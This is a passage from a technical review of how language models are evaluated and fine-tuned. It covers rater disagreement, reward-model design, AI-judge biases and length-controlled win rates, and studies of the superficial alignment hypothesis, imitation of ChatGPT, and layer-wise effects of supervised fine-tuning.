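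The studies used different scales and several versions of kappa, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, people agree more about facts than about tone, even when the same experts rate the same answers, as the two maternal-health rows show. The research reports follow the same pattern, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts. Overall, two experts chose the same report 71.4% of the time.

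Experts also disagree when they apply written criteria. HealthBench is a set of health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 186 physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether a response met a criterion. They said yes 77% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases.

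Some studies report only how often all raters agree, which is harder to compare across studies because unanimity becomes rarer as raters are added. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels and were unanimous on 39% of samples. The paper's chance level of 6.25% assumes that they used all four labels equally. If they had mostly used two of them, chance would be closer to 25%. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators were unanimous on about 25% of items.

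A group can have an overall preference even when its kappa is low. The general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study barely agreed with one another, but they chose the AI excerpt as better written in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each imitated author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI excerpts, the trained writers in an estimated 58% of comparisons and the general readers in an estimated 70%.

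People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared two replies to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to notes about them and one without. Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same reply in 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called a reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

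Leaving ties aside, people who had settled preferences but departed from them at random one time in five would give the same answer twice 68% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two people with identical preferences and the same inconsistency would also agree only 68% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement between raters could come from each rater's own inconsistency.

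### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues argue that carelessness is not the best explanation for most disagreement. They called a pair "diverging" if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. They read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four classes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset, with agreement (kappa) of 0.59 and 0.58.

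| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
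| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. An underspecified prompt allows more than one reasonable reading. When asked to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a robust database and another displayed a command prompt. Difference in length was the most common cause. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Refusals are a more common cause in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from a dataset of harmful requests.

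Zhang and colleagues conclude that over 75% of the disagreements involve individual preferences or unclear prompts, but they assigned these causes by reading the pairs afterwards. A difference in length could explain a disagreement, but careless raters would also disagree about pairs that happen to differ in length. It would help to know how often the same differences occur in pairs on which raters agree. The retest figures also show that a real part of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent, so the study is better evidence that genuine division is common than that noise is rare.

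Standard reward models don't account for either explanation. Developers usually train them on the majority vote, which discards the dissenting votes. Zhang and colleagues trained one such model to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 across all pairs where raters' preferences diverged, and larger, at 1.34, where those preferences were strong and opposite.

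The researchers also tested whether small score gaps could identify the pairs with strong opposite preferences. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen other pair. Bradley-Terry models, which turn choices into scores, reached 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority didn't help.

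### What a 60/40 vote leaves out

Suppose that 60% of votes favour response A. The Bradley-Terry formula then sets the difference in scores to:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

This vote, with the same gap of 0.41, could come from a population in which everyone mildly prefers A and picks it six times out of ten, or from one in which 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B.

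Collecting more votes doesn't help tell the two populations apart if each person votes only once. Two randomly chosen people would agree 52% of the time in both, because $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. Asking the same people again would help, because the mildly inclined people would repeat their choice 52% of the time, while the firmly divided people would always repeat theirs.

A model trained to maximize the score will give everyone A in both cases. The mildly inclined people lose little. In the divided population, 40% of people always get the response they reject, although an assistant that knew each person's group could satisfy everyone.

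### What developers can do about disagreement

One remedy is to predict a distribution of scores for each response. Zhang and colleagues' reward model gives each response's score a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and treats the difference between two scores as normally distributed. A difference within 0.5 of zero counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training fits the predicted probabilities of these outcomes to the raters' labels.

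Suppose the mean difference is 0.25 in favour of A. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that almost nobody has a strong preference. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 2, it predicts that 27% strongly prefer A and 19% strongly prefer B, so it represents how divided people are.

This model chose the raters' preferred response about as often as a standard one (66.4% against 66.3% on MultiPref). Its AUROC for detecting pairs on which raters were divided was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. A variant that predicts the share of raters giving each score had a higher AUROC on HelpSteer2, 0.65, but it chose the preferred response there slightly less often than the standard models (65.9% against 66.9% to 68.3%).

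Another remedy is to model groups of raters separately. If a developer pooled equal numbers of votes from each person in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, the 516 general readers would outvote the 28 trained writers, whereas separate scores would preserve both groups' views. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) explores judges fitted to individual experts, on the view that disagreement is part of creative evaluation and not just noise. But developers then need enough votes from each group or person, and a deployed assistant has to work out whose preferences apply.

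Developers can also give an AI judge the missing context. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) tested seven existing reward models on 10,794 votes on creative and everyday prompts from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The best model predicted the winner about 69% of the time. The researchers then had GPT-4o read each pair of responses and write criteria that would favour one response or the other, such as a preference for brevity. A reward model trained to use these criteria picked the response that matched them 97% of the time.

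That figure overstates how much context can help. GPT-4o had seen both responses when it wrote the criteria, so the test measures how well a model matches a description to a response. Real users would state their preferences beforehand, often vaguely.

More context can make responses worse. In the memory study, people preferred the reply that used notes about them in 38.7% of comparisons, preferred the reply that didn't use the notes in 41.9%, and called the rest ties. When the model had instructions to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. An assistant could ask the user for clarification instead, but AI judges may penalize this. Zhang and colleagues found that, on underspecified prompts, a judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to responses covering several interpretations and 6.94 to those asking for clarification.

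There is also a good case for averaging raters' votes. If raters share a mild preference and their disagreement is noise, combining their votes recovers the preference. When each person picks the better response 60% of the time, the majority vote of 5 people picks it 68% of the time, and that of 25 people picks it 85% of the time. A developer also needs a default for users the assistant knows nothing about.

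The minority may also lose little. Two annotators reread 50 of Jia and colleagues' pairs and found both responses acceptable in over 92% of them. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings per response and used the average for a related reason. When two responses have nearly equal average ratings, people often disagree about which is better, and a good reward model should score the two nearly equally.

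Averaging ratings accounts for how strongly people prefer a response, which a majority vote ignores. If 60% of people prefer A by one point and 40% prefer B by five, A wins the vote but B has the higher average. Neither method helps when groups want incompatible things, and both depend on who the raters are.

### How closely AI judges match people

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets with recorded human choices. With a standard prompt, the judges matched the human choice 72.3% of the time on average, ranging from 61.7% on an adversarial set to 83.1% on a set of natural instructions. Most of these judges are small and all are old, so current judges may do better. Agreement was higher in *TaP* (2025), where people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time on 300 prompts and with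 AI judges up to 90% of the time.

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its three experts' 71.4% pairwise agreement as a practical upper bound for models trained on their choices. But the experts were unanimous on 57.8% of response pairs, so a judge that always picked the majority's choice would match about 86% of individual votes ($0.578 + 0.422 \times \tfrac{2}{3}$).

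Creative writing is harder to judge. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compared judges with Reddit users' votes on 2,480 pairs of short stories. The best AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, and reward models trained on 43,827 similar pairs reached 78%. This success carried over only partly to new stories that the researchers generated. When 46 people compared the stories that a reward model ranked best and worst, they chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the other 41%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

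*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tries to remove easier clues by using 1,800 pairs of creative texts without obvious errors and excluding pairs with large differences in length. Fourteen AI judges agreed with trained annotators only 53.9% of the time on average. One reward model that reasons before scoring reached 81.8% in English, but the other two of that type scored 57% and 63%, so the design alone doesn't explain the high score. The data need some caution because the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones. The results also list almost identical English scores for two unrelated reward models, which suggests a copying error.

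In medicine, measured agreement depends heavily on which human judgement the AI judge is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which AI judges and experts agreed on 66% to 96% of items. In one of these studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. On HealthBench's criteria, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.71 for GPT-4.1 against physicians' verdicts. Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's scores for identifying "met" and "not met", with a maximum of 1.

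AI judges match human ratings most closely where people agree with each other. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, an AI judge matched the human label on 93% of items where all five annotators agreed on a simple yes or no. Jiang and colleagues found that scores from judges and reward models followed average human ratings less closely where people disagreed or rated the responses as similar. Part of this drop would occur with any judge, because when responses have almost equal average ratings, chance variation in the ratings determines much of their order.

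The judges' confidence is harder to excuse. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues' judge could call a tie, but it named a winner in 73.8% of pairs where people disagreed, about as often as in pairs where they agreed on a winner (73.1%).

### Biases of AI judges

Some judges favour the response they read first, or the one they read last. To remove the advantage of either position, Shi et al. and Fein et al. showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. A judge that always picks the first response then scores exactly 50%, but its verdicts still contain no information about quality.

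Length is harder to handle because people often prefer longer responses too. In the Reddit data, the preferred story was longer in 65% of pairs before Fein and colleagues balanced the pairs for length. A reward model trained without this balancing usually picked the longer story, and its accuracy levelled off at about 70% on the balanced test. The model had learned a real pattern in the votes, but length no longer predicted the winner in that test.

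AI judges also have preferences about tone and content that people don't consistently share. Zhang and colleagues looked at pairs of refusals that raters disagreed about. When only one refusal encouraged the user to seek professional help, the judge preferred it 77% of the time and the other 12% of the time. The judge preferred a refusal that plainly stated the model's inability to comply only 22% of the time. In the memory study, judges were much more likely than the users to choose replies that used personal notes.

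A judge may also favour responses from its own model or its developer's other models. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports that judges from the same provider changed how safe medical responses appeared. On 50 items, all four judges were also 14 to 32 percentage points more lenient than the stricter clinician, so adding judges didn't correct the leniency. Excluding the judge from the responding model's own provider looked better than a majority vote, but the researchers treat this as a hypothesis because there were so few items.

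### Win rates and length control

Much of the evidence about fine-tuned models consists of win rates on AlpacaEval and a similar benchmark, Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard has about 500 harder prompts from real users. The model under test responds to each prompt, and the judge compares its response with one from a fixed baseline model. If $p_i$ is the judge's probability of preferring the tested model on prompt $i$, the win rate over $n$ prompts is:

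$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

A judge that likes long responses inflates the win rate of a wordy model. To correct for this, AlpacaEval's developers fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In slightly simplified form:

$$p_i \approx \sigma(\theta + \phi\, t_i + \psi\, d_i)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. $\theta$ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, $t_i$ is the difference in length between the two responses to prompt $i$, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $d_i$ is the prompt's difficulty. The regression can separate $\theta$ from the effect of length, $\phi$, because the difference in length varies from prompt to prompt. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with every $t_i$ set to zero. It estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's response if both responses were equally long.

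Suppose $\theta = 0.3$, $\phi = 0.6$ and $t_i = 0.5$ on every prompt, ignoring difficulty. The ordinary win rate is $\sigma(0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.5) = \sigma(0.6)$, or 65%. The length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(0.3)$, or 57%, so about half of the lead over 50% came from length.

Length control assumes that the effect of length is a bias. If a longer response is better because it includes a necessary warning, length control removes some of the credit for that warning. It doesn't adjust for other features of style, such as headings or a friendly tone. Later versions of Arena-Hard adjust for some formatting too.

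Even a well-corrected win rate only compares a model with one baseline, according to one judge. Like preference scores, win rates don't measure quality against an absolute standard or reflect errors the judge overlooks. A 60% win rate is also ambiguous in the same way as a 60/40 vote, since the model could be slightly better on every prompt, or much better on some and worse on others. For a win rate near 50% based on 805 yes-or-no verdicts, sampling error alone is about 3.5 percentage points in either direction.

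The choice of prompts and baseline can reverse a ranking. Shi and colleagues trained two small models, one based on Llama 3 and the other on Qwen2.5. The Llama-based model scored higher on AlpacaEval, by 73.1 to 70.0, but the Qwen-based model scored higher on Arena-Hard, by 74.1 to 58.7. A judge's preference for long or short responses can also reverse a ranking. When Jia and colleagues ranked models for a user who likes long responses and for one who likes short ones, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of −0.83, meaning about nine in ten pairs of models switched order.

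In AlpacaEval's standard version, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. If a developer fine-tunes a model on responses from GPT-4 Turbo or a closely related model, the fine-tuned model's win rate may rise because its responses are better or because they now resemble what the judge would have written. The developer can't tell which from the win rate alone.

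## What does a model learn from example responses?

A model fine-tuned on GPT-4 Turbo's responses might acquire some of GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge, or it might only learn to write like GPT-4 Turbo. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argued for a general form of the second possibility, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, the long stage of text prediction that produces a base model. On this view, fine-tuning mostly teaches the model which of the many formats in its pretraining text to use with people, such as helpful answers rather than forum quarrels or exam papers.

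If the hypothesis is right, a model should need only a few examples. Mistakes in those examples might also do little harm, because the model would copy their layout and tone rather than their claims. The next section tests the second prediction.

### One thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, LLaMA 65B, on 1,000 examples, or roughly 750,000 tokens. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for stories and poems, and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but a consistent style of response. From Stack Exchange they took highly rated answers, then discarded any that were very short, very long or in the first person. They relied on votes, moderation and style rules to select the data, and their procedure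 had no step for checking facts.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses with other systems' on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's response or called a tie in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA did better than a model of the same size that the researchers had trained on 52,000 examples. These results surprised people in 2023. All of these systems are now obsolete, and developers have gone back to using millions of examples.

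Zhou and colleagues ran smaller experiments to find out what made the examples effective, using ChatGPT to grade a 7-billion-parameter model's responses from 1 to 6. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers didn't improve the grades, but filtering the answers raised them by half a point. The researchers attributed that gain to quality. However, their filter also enforced a length range and removed first-person writing, so the gain could have come from a more uniform style.

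An experiment with 30 conversations is stronger evidence for the hypothesis. Each of the 1,000 examples was a single question and answer, and the model often lost track of longer conversations. When the researchers added 30 conversations and trained again, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. There were only ten test conversations, but 30 examples can hardly teach a model to converse from nothing, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

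A better format didn't guarantee accurate content. In one test, the model trained without the extra conversations correctly said that Neil Armstrong took the first step on the Moon. When the user asked for a more vivid version, it wrote that Buzz Aldrin stepped out first.

The SFT loss was a poor guide to quality here too. As training continued, the model got worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it hadn't seen, while ChatGPT graded the model's responses more highly. The researchers had to choose the final version by hand, based on responses to 50 separate prompts.

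### Taking the examples apart

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested whether a model needs both the instruction and the response in each example to learn to follow instructions. They left each instruction blank and otherwise used the ordinary SFT loss, so the model never saw which instruction a response answered.

Hewitt and colleagues used LIMA's examples and two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They compared each resulting model with a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on the complete pairs. A win rate of 50% on AlpacaEval, with the length correction described in the previous section, would mean that deleting the instructions made no difference.

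The Llama model trained on responses alone won 43.3% of comparisons, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. The figures for OLMo were 43.7% and 4.7%. Some responses begin by restating the question, which could have revealed the instruction, so the researchers removed most of these restatements and trained OLMo again. It still won 43.3%. They also replaced the labels that mark the user's and the assistant's turns with meaningless letters, and the Llama model still won 41.8%.

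Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to teach a model which kind of response belongs to which instruction. The instructions do help, since both models stayed below 50%, but most of the improvement over the base model came without them.

The likely explanation is that base models already know which responses fit. Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of unrelated examples and checked whether a model gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the other example's response:

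$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

This held 80.4% of the time for the Llama base model and 77.4% for the fine-tuned version. For OLMo, the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%. Longer responses usually have lower total probabilities, so some of the failures may reflect length rather than a poor match.

A base model can rank responses well and still not answer, because it may give some other kind of text a higher probability than any response. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", a base model gives another recipe request a probability of 0.9, a tiramisu recipe 0.001, and a cover letter 0.000001. If training on responses made anything that looks like an answer 100,000 times more likely relative to other text, the recipe would have about 99% of the probability shared among these three. The cover letter would gain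 by the same factor but remain unlikely. Training would only need to make answers in general more likely, because the base model already ranked the recipe above the letter.

On this account, the model still needs examples of good answers. Hewitt and colleagues tested that too, by training on complete pairs from one narrow task at a time and then giving the model ordinary requests. The tasks were short Python programs (374 examples), school mathematics problems (1,000), poems (571), recipes (1,000) and records of chess games (1,000).

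| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The percentages are win rates against the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA's full pairs. Every task except chess produced a model that answered general questions in ordinary prose. For example, the model trained on poems didn't write a poem when asked how US states got their names. Some traces of the training tasks remained. The recipe model began its answer with a hyphen, as in the ingredient lists it was trained on. The mathematics model often ended with the marker that introduces a final number, but it used the full mathematical format mainly for questions that resembled its training problems.

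The chess model was an exception, answering almost everything with chess moves. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this is partly because chess games open in so few ways, which makes the first tokens of a response very predictable. If so, behavior learned from narrow training spreads to other requests when the model can learn one fixed way to begin a response.

The experiment shows that a model can follow instructions without training on a broad range of good responses. Such responses can still help, since training on LIMA's responses alone gave a win rate of about 43%, well above any of the narrow tasks. The narrowly trained models could also give badly wrong answers. One listed Georgia among the states named after Native American tribes and added that the name came from "the King of Georgia".

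Finally, Hewitt and colleagues did without training. They wrote a tiny language model consisting of three rules and multiplied its probabilities by those of the Llama base model:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a possible next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules give each token a score. One rule steadily raises the score for ending the response as the response gets longer. Another penalizes tokens that have already appeared. The last changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it lowers the scores of "I" and "We" because base models often begin mistaken refusals with them. Adding 4 to a token's score multiplies its probability by about 55 relative to a token whose score stays the same.

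With all three rules, the win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. It fell to 10.4% without the rule about endings, to 14.3% without the repetition penalty, and to 16.3% without the 15 fixed changes. The rules contain no information about tiramisu or the states, so whatever the model said about them came from the base model. The result also shows that the change from base model to assistant does not have to be complicated, at least for a weak assistant. This assistant was very weak, and the researchers considered only one of the three sample responses they printed a good answer. The model they compared the assistant with was itself limited, with 7 billion parameters and about a thousand training examples.

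A base model might also have learned to follow instructions before these experiments began. Developers increasingly include instructions and responses in pretraining data, and Hewitt and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Llama-2. Reassuringly, the results were similar for OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included such data. But ordinary web pages contain many questions followed by answers, and no experiment with an existing base model can remove their influence.

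### The hypothesis as a program length

"Knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" are vague terms, and both sides could claim the same results. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced them with a quantity. A task $T$ consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score $\delta$ when the program can use the model:

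$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to the weights, and its score is the average over the inputs. Without a model, a program that solves school mathematics problems would presumably be enormous, since it would have to contain everything needed to understand the questions. The restated hypothesis is that many such tasks need only a short program when that program can use a pretrained model.

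Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built many programs and measured their lengths, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. Some programs contained a prompt with a few worked examples. Others contained extra weights to add to the model, or training examples and the code to fine-tune on them. Standard software libraries didn't count towards the length.

The programs that contain examples use the model itself to compress the text. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the year "1931" in the first section would take 2.3 bits at a probability of 0.2 and 0.15 bits at 0.9. The total for a response is its SFT loss in different units. An example to which the model already gives high probability therefore adds little to the program, even if it is long. If we assume an average of two bits per token, LIMA's 750,000 tokens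 would fit into about 190 kilobytes.

The main estimates come from tasks with known answers or checkable results, used here as proxies for open-ended tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base version of Olmo3-32B solved 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) and 78.4% with one of about 151 kilobytes. Without a program, none of the base models solved more than 29.6%. For translation from English to French, a program of about half a kilobyte raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

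Instruction following took larger programs. The best scores on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable constraints such as word limits, needed roughly one to three megabytes. That is tiny compared with the terabytes of pretraining data, but about a thousand times more than the "few kilobytes" in the paper's abstract. IFEval is also a narrow measure of instruction following. When the researchers adapted a network with random weights and no pretraining, it still scored 26.6%, presumably because even nonsense meets some of the constraints.

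### More data keeps helping

Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance often keeps rising well beyond a thousand examples. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) and Lambert (2025) take the hypothesis to mean that a model with the necessary knowledge should reach its best score after very little fine-tuning. On many tasks it doesn't, so they conclude that the hypothesis is incomplete.

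The new definition addresses this by including the target score. Half a kilobyte can be enough to score 72% on a set of problems even if scoring 90% takes gigabytes. The two sides' measurements can therefore both be right, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues report similar ones. Even their largest programs barely improved on the 78.4% for Olmo3-32B, while the score of a smaller model, SmolLM3, didn't level off until the programs reached about 6 gigabytes.

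This is a fair answer to the narrow objection, but it gives up much of the original claim. Zhou and colleagues had said that pretraining supplies almost everything. In the new version, pretraining supplies enough for a "relatively high" score with a "relatively small" program. The researchers decline to put numbers on either because they see no principled way to choose them, so it would be hard to find a result that this version excludes.

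Their own comparison with finished assistants also leaves open the possibility that the critics may be right. Their best IFEval score with SmolLM3's base version was 49.6%, while the version its developers had fully trained as an assistant scored 70.5%. In mathematics, the scores were 58.4% and 82.8%. The developers' training data included the training sets for both benchmarks, which probably explains part of the difference, and better programs may exist. Still, the simplest explanation is that the later training added something the short programs didn't.

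A more basic difficulty with open-ended responses is that the definition needs a scoring rule, and the length of the shortest program depends on which rule someone chooses. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* compares a model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one fine-tuned on 1,000 worked mathematics problems, using the problems from the GSM8K test. The model trained on mathematics was far more accurate, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA model's responses more often, although many of them were wrong. Which dataset prepares a model better for these problems therefore depends on whether responses are scored by accuracy or by the judge's preference.

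### Copying ChatGPT

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) had already found a similar gap between judged quality and accuracy. At the time, many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's responses and announcing that these models nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters in the same way. They collected roughly 87,000 examples that people had posted online, including multi-turn dialogues.

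The first results looked excellent, and the researchers write that they were surprised. About 70 crowd workers compared the best model's responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated the model's responses as equal or better about 70% of the time. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

On benchmarks of general knowledge, coding and factual questions, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and adding more examples didn't help. The researchers also tried a dataset targeted at Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers. It contained about 6,000 similar questions with ChatGPT's answers.

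| Training data | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT examples | 10% | 15% |
| Targeted questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Format could explain much of both the drop after broad imitation and the gain after targeted imitation, although the simplest interpretation is that the models lost knowledge in the first case and gained some in the second. An answer counts as right only if it matches the expected words exactly. A model that has learned to reply in friendly paragraphs may know the answer and still get no credit, while 6,000 examples of very short answers teach the format that the test requires. Gudibande and colleagues mention a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the models lost knowledge, though they are good evidence that the models gained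 little.

The models did learn ChatGPT's format and tone. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations, it did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second response from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 judged that 57% of the base model's responses had an authoritative tone. After fine-tuning, 98% did, the same as for ChatGPT.

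One pair of answers shows why raters missed the difference. Someone asked how actor-critic methods, a family of learning algorithms, improve on an older method called REINFORCE. ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, and the researchers marked the imitation model's as completely inaccurate. A crowd worker who doesn't know the algorithms would see two confident, well-organized explanations.

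The imitation models also stayed on task far better than their base models, and they produced less toxic text because they had learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does. But using a larger base model improved accuracy much more than adding examples did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also warned that copying a better-informed model's answers could train a model to guess, a risk discussed in a later section.

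Developers have kept training models on other models' responses despite the warning in the paper's title. The NVIDIA collection in the first section has more than nine million such responses, about a hundred times as many as Gudibande and colleagues used, and they include long passages of reasoning, which ChatGPT's responses didn't have in 2023. Gudibande and colleagues had said that broad imitation would need an enormous and far more varied dataset than theirs. So their finding applies to small base models and modest collections of chat, not to everything developers now do with a stronger model's responses.

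### What changes inside the network

If fine-tuning mostly selects a format, it should leave most of a network's internal processing unchanged. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer turns every token's representation, a long list of numbers, into a new one. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared these representations in base models and their SFT versions. They used the OLMo2 family, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B, because the developers had released SFT versions without later preference training.

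The representations hardly differed until the final layers. Zhao and colleagues used a similarity measure that equals 1 when two models' representations show the same pattern of similarities and differences among the same inputs. In the 32-billion-parameter model, this measure stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last. In a separate fine-tuning run with the 13-billion-parameter model, the weights of the last layer changed about twice as much as those of the early layers.

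The model seems to process the question as before and then word the answer differently, but another of the paper's experiments complicates this interpretation. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into five blocks of layers and fine-tuned only some of them, using mathematics problems as a stand-in with known answers. If the important changes happened in the final layers, training only the last block should have worked well, but it was among the worst choices. In the smallest model, it gave 13.5% accuracy, compared with 19% from training all the layers. Training a single block in the middle of the 7-billion-parameter model gave 37.5%, compared with 28% from training all the layers.

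Similarly, when Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only a model's output layer, which turns the final representation into token probabilities, accuracy on mathematics problems stayed low. Layers that change a lot are therefore not necessarily those where change is useful. The last layers may change the most only because they are closest to the loss.

There is still fairly little evidence that instruction following resides in particular layers. When Zhao and colleagues exchanged blocks between a base model and its SFT version, scores on a general knowledge test changed by 0.003 or less, too little to show where it resides. Learning to solve mathematics problems may also require changes to the model that learning a friendlier tone doesn't.

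Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, examined one feature of style, the habit of explaining things by analogy. He gave models prompts such as "explain how bar codes work technically" and matching prompts that asked for an analogy. At a chosen layer he averaged the representations for each kind of prompt and subtracted:

$$v = \mu_{\text{analogy}} - \mu_{\text{literal}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to a model's representations while it answers a literal prompt should push it towards analogies. Xu tried this on seven base models and their assistant versions, and an AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5 on analogy, fluency and instruction-following. The table gives the best harmonic mean of the three scores, an average that a single low score pulls down sharply.

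| Model family | Base models | Assistant versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (three sizes) | 1.36–1.88 | 3.52–3.90 |
| Llama-3.1 (one size) | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 (three sizes) | 2.57–3.05 | 3.14–3.23 |

Xu could compute such a direction in every base model, but it was much more effective in Qwen's. Qwen's developers had included instruction data in pretraining, while Gemma's had kept pretraining and instruction tuning separate. He concludes that exposure to instructions, at any stage, makes the model's existing direction usable, and he counts this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

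The data support only a weaker conclusion. Subtracting the averages of two differently worded sets of prompts will always give some direction, so finding one in a base model means little by itself. Gemma's base models also scored only about 1.2 out of 5 for following the instruction. Even with perfect scores for analogy and fluency, the harmonic mean of the three would have been 2.4, so the low scores may show only that these models couldn't answer the question. Llama-3.1 also complicates the conclusion, because Xu lists its pretraining as free of instruction data, like Gemma's, yet its base model did noticeably better.

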